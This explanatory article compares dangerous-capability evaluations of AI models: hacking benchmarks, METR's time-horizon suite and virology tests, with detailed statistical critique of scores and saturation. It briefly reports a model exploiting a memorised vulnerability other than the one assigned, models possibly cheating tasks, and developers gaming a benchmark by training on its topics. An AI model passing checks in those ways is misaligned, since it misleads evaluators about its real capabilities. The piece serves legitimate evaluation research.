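The 100% is not directly comparable with CAISI's ExploitBench scores. In July, CAISI reported 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. Those scores must include partial credit, because The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that neither model achieved full code execution on any task. But CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 doesn't state how many attempts CAISI made per task or how it combined them, so readers can't tell from it whether the two metrics are the same.

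OpenAI says its scoring is consistent with the test's intended method and that a recent change brought it closer to the public leaderboard. But the research group Epoch AI describes the leaderboard's main metric as the average share of flags across attempts. Averaging gives a lower score than pooling whenever a model's results vary. Astra's lead over Kimi K3 is clear under either method, because Astra achieved full code execution on all 41 vulnerabilities and Kimi K3 on none. The scoring method matters more for close comparisons, such as Sol's 78.5% against the 70% that OpenAI lists for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

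### Twenty newer vulnerabilities

OpenAI warned that the perfect score may be inflated. ExploitBench uses published vulnerabilities, so a model's training data may include discussions of them or even solutions. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, then recalled a different published one and exploited that instead. ExploitBench's checks test how much control a model gains, so a model can pass them using a vulnerability other than the assigned one.

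ExploitGym, a larger test, does exclude it. An AI judge must confirm that the model used the intended vulnerability, and the test gives no partial credit. Astra solved 42.4% of the 869 challenges and Sol solved 30.3%, a difference several times larger than sampling error would explain.

OpenAI built an internal version of ExploitBench to test Astra on vulnerabilities it could not have memorised. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as 20 high-severity vulnerabilities in the same browser engine. They became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's rate of full code execution was 39.0% and Sol's was 5.5%.

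Memorisation may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the scoring changed too. Pooled scoring, which counts a vulnerability as solved if any attempt succeeds, can only give multiples of 5% on 20 vulnerabilities, so the 39.0% must be an average over several attempts. A model with a 39% chance of success on every attempt would get a perfect pooled score on the original 41 vulnerabilities about 3% of the time. The change in scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but it could explain much of it.

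The newer test may also be harder. It requires attacks to work on official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not permit full code execution. If five of them didn't, the highest possible score would be 75%, and Astra's score would be more than half of that.

Sol's 5.5% is too low for a different reason. ExploitBench stops each attempt after 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley chose this limit so that prices and server speeds would not affect the scores. But it penalises a model that works in many small steps, and OpenAI found that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's rate is then a little over three times Sol's, down from about seven times, which still separates the two models much better than if both had scored near the maximum.

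### FrontierCyber's difficulty tiers

ExploitBench tells a model where the vulnerability is. FrontierCyber gives the model a real system, such as a phone, a database or a browser, and an objective, such as reading a protected file. Irregular does not plant vulnerabilities or suggest a route to the objective. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a value hidden in the system, which it can obtain only by reaching the objective.

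Nobody knows in advance how hard such a challenge is, so Irregular predicts its difficulty and assigns it to one of four tiers, from Easy to Elite. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* says the prediction is based on properties of the system and the objective, including how closely security researchers have already examined the software, how strong its defences are and how many steps an attack would probably need. After models attempt the challenges, Irregular compares its predictions with what the models achieved.

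The published results for Astra and Sol use the predicted tiers. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The last column of the table gives Astra's gain in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of success), the scale the 1PL model uses for ability.

| Predicted tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
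| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | not defined |

Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, and Sol's rate on Easy was the lowest of its three non-zero rates. Irregular's article reports these figures but doesn't explain the pattern. Chance could account for the reversal between Medium and Hard. OpenAI's system card lists seven challenges as Elite, which leaves 219 for the other tiers. The text of Irregular's article doesn't give the number in each tier, but even if all 219 were split equally between Medium and Hard, Astra's nine-point difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Sol's difference is smaller, at two points.

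Seeing the reversal in both models adds little evidence, because they attempted the same challenges. If several Hard challenges happen to be easier than Irregular predicted, both models will score higher on that tier. The results don't support the prediction that Hard challenges are harder than Medium ones, but they don't establish that the Hard ones are easier either.

Astra solved about twice as large a share of Easy challenges as of Medium ones, while Sol solved similar shares of both. Under the 1PL model, a more capable AI has the same log-odds advantage on every item, so Astra's gain over Sol in log-odds should be similar across tiers if the challenges within each tier are about equally difficult. Instead, the gain is more than twice as large on Easy as on Medium or Hard. The Medium and Hard tiers may mix challenges that both AIs can solve with many that are far beyond either, so that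 an increase in ability changes only a few results. Or success on Easy challenges may depend more sharply on ability, which the 2PL model would represent as higher discrimination.

An evaluator would need each model's results on each challenge to choose between these explanations. Irregular cautions that a single prediction can be wrong and recommends judging a model across the whole set. That advice makes sense for comparing Astra and Sol, since a wrong label doesn't change their totals of 86 and 34. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the tiers to measure how dangerous a model is.

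Difficulty also changes over time, because software companies fix old vulnerabilities and researchers publish new ones, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the test and at the same time. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, in Irregular's earlier evaluation and 15% in September. Comparing Astra's 38% with Sol's older result would have made Astra look about four times as successful as Sol, instead of about two and a half times as successful under the same conditions.

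### Seven challenges that neither model solved

Astra's failure to solve any of the seven Elite challenges is fairly good evidence that they are harder than the Hard ones, even though the Medium and Hard tiers seem to differ little in difficulty. If Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones, Astra, which solved 39% of the Hard tier, would fail all seven only about 3% of the time. Sol also solved none, but that would be unsurprising even if the two tiers were equally hard, because Sol solved only 17% of the Hard tier and would fail all seven about 27% of the time.

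Each model failed all seven challenges, but its success rate on such challenges could still be well above zero. If we treat each challenge as a single trial, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 41% for both models. Despite their equal scores, Astra might be close to solving several of the challenges while Sol has no useful approach to any of them. Some of the seven may also have no solution because, as with Zero Energy, nobody put one there.

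Partial credit could help break this tie, as it did on ExploitBench. Irregular places markers in its test systems to detect partial progress, and it gives separate credit for discoveries such as a real vulnerability that the model couldn't turn into a full attack. But its comparison of Astra and Sol on the Elite tier reports only full solves.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking even though it solved none of the seven Elite challenges. ExploitBench could not have justified that rating, because it supplies known vulnerabilities and OpenAI's definition requires unknown ones or new kinds of attack. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did when they set Astra to work on a browser and an operating system. They ran it at its highest effort setting with up to 64 helper agents, and gave it no ideas about how to proceed. Astra's first successful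 attack on the browser took 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Irregular and OpenAI used different targets and settings, so their results don't contradict each other, but Astra's success in OpenAI's tests is a good reason not to treat its failure on the Elite challenges as a limit on what it can do.

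## METR's task suite, which measures difficulty in human working time

METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks and uses the time they take on each one as its difficulty. Unlike Irregular's tiers, this scale shows how much harder one task is than another, as well as which is harder. A model's score is its time horizon, the human working time of tasks that it completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so only some of them test hacking. The time horizon matters for dangerous capabilities because it indicates how much work a model could do unsupervised.

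### From timed people to a time horizon

METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt its tasks, according to its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, METR uses an expert's estimate.

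Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve of item response theory, to the model's results. Nguyen and Fithian give the formula:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task with human time t, and METR chooses α and β separately for each model to fit its results best. The left side is the log-odds of success. Because log₂ t goes up by one whenever t doubles, each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by β. When p is one half, the left side is zero, which gives the 50% time horizon:

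t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

Suppose METR measures t in minutes and finds α = 4.8 and β = 0.6. The 50% horizon is 2⁸, or 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success equal log 4 (about 1.39), which is about 52 minutes for this model.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can also have a chance of success well above or below 50% on a particular four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

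### Human time in place of item difficulty

The right side of METR's formula can also be written as β(log₂ t₅₀ − log₂ t), which has the same form as the 2PL model's a(θ − δ). The logarithm of the horizon corresponds to ability, the logarithm of human time corresponds to difficulty, and β sets the slope of the curve. The 2PL model has a separate slope for each item, but METR's has one for each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with one slope for all AI models, which METR had also tried, predicted held-out results better on 11 of their 12 measures. With a shared slope, the formula is a 1PL model in which human time fixes the difficulties in advance.

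METR sets each task's difficulty by how long it takes people, before any model attempts it. A task that takes people 30 hours therefore has a place on METR's scale even if every model solves it or none does, in which case the models' results alone couldn't determine its difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared these estimates with the human times. Human time was a good predictor overall, but the relationship was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. A model whose horizon rose from 3 to 30 minutes therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

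The best models passed the flat stretch long ago, and for the strongest models in the study, the new curves nearly match the old ones. The concern for current models is that nobody knows the shape of the relationship beyond 30 hours, roughly where METR's data stopped. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same slope there. If the slope flattened again, a model only slightly more able than another could have twice its horizon.

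They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's horizons therefore rank models much as a plain 1PL analysis of the same results would.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

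METR first put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, in which it draws random samples from its tasks and runs, refits the curve to each sample, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. METR's January comparison lists a slightly different interval for the same estimate, with an upper limit of 21 hours 8 minutes. On the new suite, the estimate rose only to 5 hours 20 minutes, but the upper limit fell to about 12 hours.

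The table shows how far each limit lies from the estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6. METR reported 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, so the last row uses 16 hours as the estimate.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
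| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.1 | 16 h or more | 8.5 h to 55 h | 1.9 | 3.4 |

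For the weaker models, the upper and lower limits are about equally far from the estimate. As models approach the top of the suite, the lower limit stays within a factor of two or three of the estimate, while the upper limit moves further above it. The added long tasks brought the upper limit closer to the estimate for Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had a wider interval than Opus 4.5 had on the old suite.

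### Why the upper limit widens first

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks the model often fails as well as tasks it often solves. The next table shows the success rates METR's formula predicts for three imaginary models, all with β = 0.6.

| Human time of the task | 4-hour horizon | 16-hour horizon | 64-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 77% | 92% |
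| 16 hours | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| 64 hours | 8% | 23% | 50% |

Suppose a model's true horizon is 16 hours. METR can rule out a horizon of 4 hours using the many tasks of a few hours or less, because a model with a 4-hour horizon would fail them much more often. On four-hour tasks, its success rate would be 27 percentage points lower. Ruling out a horizon of 64 hours is harder, because a model with that horizon would have a success rate only 15 points higher on four-hour tasks. The best tasks for this comparison take people between 16 and 64 hours, and Time Horizon 1.1 has five tasks of 16 hours or more.

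The shortage of long tasks can push the upper limit of METR's bootstrapped confidence interval far beyond the longest task. Suppose a model fails only two of the longest tasks. If METR drew 228 tasks at random from its 228, with repeats allowed, about 13% of the samples would contain neither. Those samples have almost nothing to bring the curve down to 50%, so it may not reach that level until far beyond the longest task. The upper limit depends on the highest 2.5% of the estimates, so samples like these can easily determine it. Losing two short tasks that the model solved makes little difference, because dozens of similar ones remain. METR's actual procedure also samples groups of related tasks and individual runs, but the shortage of long tasks affects it in the same way.

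The choice of statistical method also matters more near the ceiling, because the data largely determine the fitted curve only when a suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting the error in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

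### Claude Mythos Preview at the top of the suite

METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that it was very hard to tell capability levels apart in the range Opus 4.6 had reached.

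The upper limits of the intervals mean little at this level. Mythos Preview has a higher estimate than Opus 4.6 but a lower upper limit, 55 hours against 66. Both limits are well beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so they depend on the shape of the fitted curve and are no reason to think Opus 4.6 might be more capable on very long tasks.

The lower limits are more useful. If a government had set a threshold at a 50% horizon of one eight-hour working day, Mythos Preview's lower limit of 8.5 hours would be evidence that the model had crossed it. The same measurement couldn't show whether the model had crossed a threshold of 40 hours.

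### Overlapping intervals and the 80% horizon

The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the interval for Opus 4.6, but overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two models differ. METR's intervals show how much an estimate might have changed if METR had used an entirely different set of tasks. If the new tasks were unusually hard for AI, both models' horizons would fall, and their order might stay the same. A better comparison would use the ratio of the two horizons, with both estimated from the same random samples of tasks. This ratio would usually be more certain than either horizon alone.

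This defence works well in the middle of the suite but less well near the top, because only tasks that one model solves and the other fails help to rank them. Suppose one model solves all five of the longest tasks and another solves three. The two tasks on which they differ both favour the first model. If two equally capable models differed on two tasks, both tasks would favour the same model half the time.

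Six attempts at each of five tasks give much less information than one attempt at each of 30 tasks, because a model's results on the same task tend to be the same. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent given METR's fitted success rates, a model would get the same result on every attempt at a task in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%.

Another option is to compare 80% horizons, which are shorter and so fall in a part of the suite with many more tasks. With β = 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. Two models whose 50% horizons METR can't measure well may still have clearly different success rates on tasks of that length.

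But METR reads both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) acknowledges that the 80% horizon is therefore not a fully independent estimate. If a model improves only on very long tasks, its fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it hasn't got worse at any task. The two horizons can also rank models differently. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.9 has an 80% horizon of about 4.1 hours, which puts it ahead of the 16-hour model with a slope of 0.6. If all models share a slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both give the same ranking.

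METR may also overstate the absolute length of the 80% horizon, by about tenfold according to Moss (2026) in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss argues that METR's curve gives a model's success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it, because a rate that is already high has little room to rise.

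Nguyen and Fithian's results make an error that large seem unlikely for the strongest AI models. Their most detailed statistical model allows tasks of the same length to vary in difficulty, and its success curves for those AI models are nearly the same as the curves from simpler statistical models. They define the 80% horizon by average success over all tasks of a given length. Moss's criticism is more relevant to someone who wants to know how an AI model will do on one particular task. GPT-5 always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, so the average can be too high or too low for any one task.

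METR could avoid the long tasks altogether by measuring an even stricter horizon, such as 99%. It has decided against this because the measurement would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Noisy human times

METR's difficulty scale depends on accurate human timings, which are weakest for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. Its contractors also know less about each task's background than someone who does similar work in their regular job, so METR thinks its human times are probably longer than experts would take.

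*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the human times treated as uncertain, which made the horizons' intervals 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which makes sense because a task that many people fail is harder than the times of those who succeeded suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the best models' horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

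These errors affect the horizons in hours more than the ranking of the models. If METR's contractors are all twice as slow as real experts, every model's horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the models stay in the same order. A factor of 2.3 would matter a great deal to a government that had set a threshold in hours. Errors on individual tasks can change the ranking if the models solve different tasks. They matter most at the top of the suite, where the results depend heavily on a handful of estimated times.

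### Changing the task list

Time Horizon 1.1 changed some models' horizons substantially, even though most of the old tasks remained. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

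Part of any such change is noise. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, and ran five models on the original tasks in both the old software and Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 minutes to 270. A lead of a third or less between two models' separately published horizons is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable.

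A small number of tasks also makes the results easier to manipulate. shash42 (2025) points out in *How to game the METR plot* that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range the best models occupied during 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on those topics, perhaps without meaning to influence the test. A reply to the post defends METR's work by citing six years of steady growth and similar trends in other data. This is a good defence of the trend, which draws on many models and tasks, but it doesn't help rank two current models, because both can lie close to the trend line even if one is more capable.

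### Longer tasks and graded work

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on capabilities that could speed up AI research, and its full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks estimated to take humans much longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

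The longer tasks appear to have raised the suite's ceiling. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is two and a half times the level at which METR had called its measurements unreliable. But human times for such long tasks are harder to check, and they lie beyond the range in which Nguyen and Fithian tested the link between human time and difficulty for AI.

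People grade the open-ended tasks using their own judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Grades like these can separate models that all complete a task but differ in the quality of their work. But graders may disagree, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

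### AISI's time horizons for hacking

AISI applies the same idea to its suite of short hacking tasks, each of which tests a particular skill. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Later models exceeded that trend, and Help Net Security reported that progress was faster than earlier projections. AISI's and METR's doubling times are not directly comparable because the organisations use different tasks, test conditions and measurement periods.

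AISI's suite has even fewer long tasks than METR's, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rarely failed the six longest. AISI can therefore say that both models have long time horizons, but the upper limits on those horizons depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

AISI needs the token cap to calculate a horizon, but the cap also changes what the horizon measures. A model that learns to solve the same tasks with fewer tokens will get a longer horizon under the cap, even if it can't solve any task that it previously failed with an unlimited budget.

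## Biology tests on which models outscore experts

METR uses people to measure how hard each task is, while evaluators of biological risk more often compare models with human experts. The experts answer the same questions as the models, and their average score is the expert baseline. The best models passed the first of these baselines in 2024. On several tests they now score far above the experts but well below the maximum, and the newest models' scores are almost the same.

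### Three question tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, often with an image, according to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for picking all the true ones and none of the false ones.

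All-or-nothing scoring makes the scores look low. If every question has five statements and mistakes are independent, someone who judges 74% of the statements correctly gets 22% of the questions right, and someone who judges 90% correctly gets 59%. The experts score roughly 22% and the newest models roughly 59%, so the newest models may misjudge only about one statement in ten.

LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research skills, such as reading figures. Test-takers can decline to answer, so an evaluator can report correct answers as a share of all questions or only of those attempted. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) set has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. It tests background knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing gives a score of about 25%, which leaves only 75 points of the scale to measure knowledge.

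### Virology scores since 2025

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the virology test, about twice the expert average of 22.1%. The table adds results for later models from Anthropic. According to the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic recently updated how it runs the test so that newer models can use their reasoning settings. The card includes results from both versions for two models.

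| Test-taker | Earlier version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (average) | 22.1% | |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 58% |

The test clearly separates o3 and Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, but it doesn't separate the last four models from one another. Opus 5 leads Mythos 5 by three points on the earlier version and trails it by four on the updated one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and they could be due to sampling error, since a score of 58% on 322 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If each model answered its own random sample of questions, an evaluator would need about 2,400 questions per model to reliably detect a true difference between 55% and 59%. Comparing the models question by question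 on the same test would require fewer, but probably still more than 322.

The newest models are therefore tied well below the maximum score. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation, and it has several possible causes. The models may share a weakness, such as misreading laboratory images, or the answer key may contain mistakes, so that even a model that knew the right answers would lose points.

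### Expert baselines and the room above them

An expert baseline averages the scores of people who each know part of a field. A model can pass it by knowing a fair amount about every part, and can then keep improving until it answers every question correctly. The lower the experts' average, the more room a model has to improve after passing it.

AISI reports its chemistry and biology results relative to expert baselines. It has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the biology baseline. The best models released by October 2025 scored up to 60% above it, which works out to about 61% of the available marks. On the questions about troubleshooting failed experiments, the best models scored almost 90% above the experts.

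The next table compares these leads with the largest lead possible on each test. The VCT score is from Mythos 5.1, and the LAB-Bench score is from Mythos Preview, which used software tools on the questions about figures.

| Test | Expert baseline | Best or latest model's score | Lead over experts | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | 58% | 162% | 352% |
| AISI biology questions | 38% | about 61% | up to 60% | 163% |
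| AISI biology troubleshooting | 44% | about 83% | almost 90% | 127% |
| LAB-Bench figures | 77% | 89% | 16% | 30% |

The model's lead over experts is largest on VCT, which also has the most room left for improvement. On the LAB-Bench figure questions, the lead is only 16%, but the model is within 11 points of the maximum. So a headline such as "90% better than experts" doesn't show whether a test is close to saturation. Readers also need the baseline, which AISI publishes.

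An expert baseline also applies only to the questions and people it was measured on. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on the text-only part of VCT, where the expert baseline is 21.1%. Text-only scores are not comparable with scores on the whole test, even though the two baselines are only a point apart, because the questions with images may be much harder or easier for models than for people. SecureBio notes that experts often answer only a subset of the questions. If they get the questions closest to their own field, their average will be higher than on the full test.

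### Faulty answers and a lower ceiling

If the answer key is wrong on one question in ten, a model that knows every correct answer scores 90%. A model that scores higher has repeated some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it saw the answers during training. The mistakes also narrow the gap between models. If the mistakes fall at random, models that know 90% and 95% of the answers score 81% and 85.5%.

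All-or-nothing scoring makes the problem worse. If the key is wrong on 2% of statements and each question has five, almost 10% of the questions are faulty. The key would have to be wrong on about a tenth of the statements to lower the ceiling on VCT to 59%. That would be a high rate for a test whose questions other experts reviewed, so a faulty key could explain part of the plateau but probably not all of it. Mistakes in the key are also hard to notice on a test this difficult, because when an expert disagrees with the key, it looks like the expert got the question wrong.

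Errors in automatic grading can distort scores, as a faulty answer key can. Anthropic also runs a SecureBio test of DNA design, which scores designs for ten targets on five criteria. Every model in its comparison gets the maximum on two criteria. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one target. Anthropic doubts that differences on the remaining criteria reflect real ability, because the grader may reject some valid designs and accept others that would not work. Such errors would lower the best models' scores and raise those of weaker models. Anthropic plans to stop reporting the test.

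### Tests that still show differences

Anthropic's longer virology tasks, in which a model works through a whole design problem, don't separate the newest models much better than VCT does. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1 on the two tasks, and the older Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94.

A sequence-design task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics distinguishes between models better. The model receives measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicts the results for others and proposes new ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people with skills in both biology and machine learning, so Anthropic can compare a model with their 75th percentile and top scorer as well as the average. Mythos 5.1 had higher median design scores than Mythos 5 and Opus 5, but about the same prediction scores.

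Anthropic has also changed how it scores this task. It used to report the best design from each attempt and the accuracy of predictions over all sequences, and it now adds the median quality of the designs and the accuracy on the top 5% of sequences because these show differences between recent models more clearly. The change makes sense because one excellent design can hide many poor ones, which is also why averaging attempts is better than pooling them on ExploitBench. But an evaluator who looks for measures that separate the models will sometimes find one that does so by chance. Each model made only eight attempts, so the new measures will be more convincing if they give the same ranking in later tests.

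On a second Dyno task, the ranking depends on the resources available, which a single ability score would not show. Mythos 5.1 was the best model in two of five conditions, and Opus 5 did slightly better in two others.

Refusals complicate comparisons between developers. SecureBio tested an unreleased model on two more biology tests, one on human pathology and the other on molecular biology. After correction for refusals, the model scored higher than all the others except Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4. Those two did better on the questions they answered but refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. If a model refuses 60% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right, its score is 28% when refusals count as failures and 70% when they are excluded. The second figure may be too high, because the questions a model answers could be easier than the ones it refuses.

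### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A high score on a question test measures a model's knowledge, but the risk depends on what people can do with its help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

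The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, which was not a significant difference. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference on that task was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%).

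The trial had a floor effect of its own, with only nine completions among 153 people. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Pooling results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI help raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

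Partial progress was more informative, as on the cyber ranges. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than a significant result on the main outcome.

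Participants could use o3, which had scored about twice the expert average on VCT. A model can therefore outscore virologists on written questions without greatly helping a beginner with lab work. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants often got incorrect recommendations on one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more were no more likely to grow cells successfully.

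AISI's findings are more favourable to AI help. In one study, non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan as a group using only the internet. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' randomised trial, because writing a plan is closer to what question tests measure than carrying one out is. AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But heavier users may have been more motivated, and AISI has published few details of these studies. The trial is better evidence about practical work, at least for the models it tested.

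The trial began with the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI models including o3, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. All of these models had been available for at least 15 months by December 2026. Later models score higher on VCT, and people have had more practice using them. The trial can't show how much a beginner would gain from a current model, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

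### Whether a threshold decision needs a ranking

A tie between two models matters less if both receive the same safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether a model has reached CB-1, so it treats its recent models as if they had. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 therefore both get protections such as automatic filters and security against theft, regardless of which one knows more virology.

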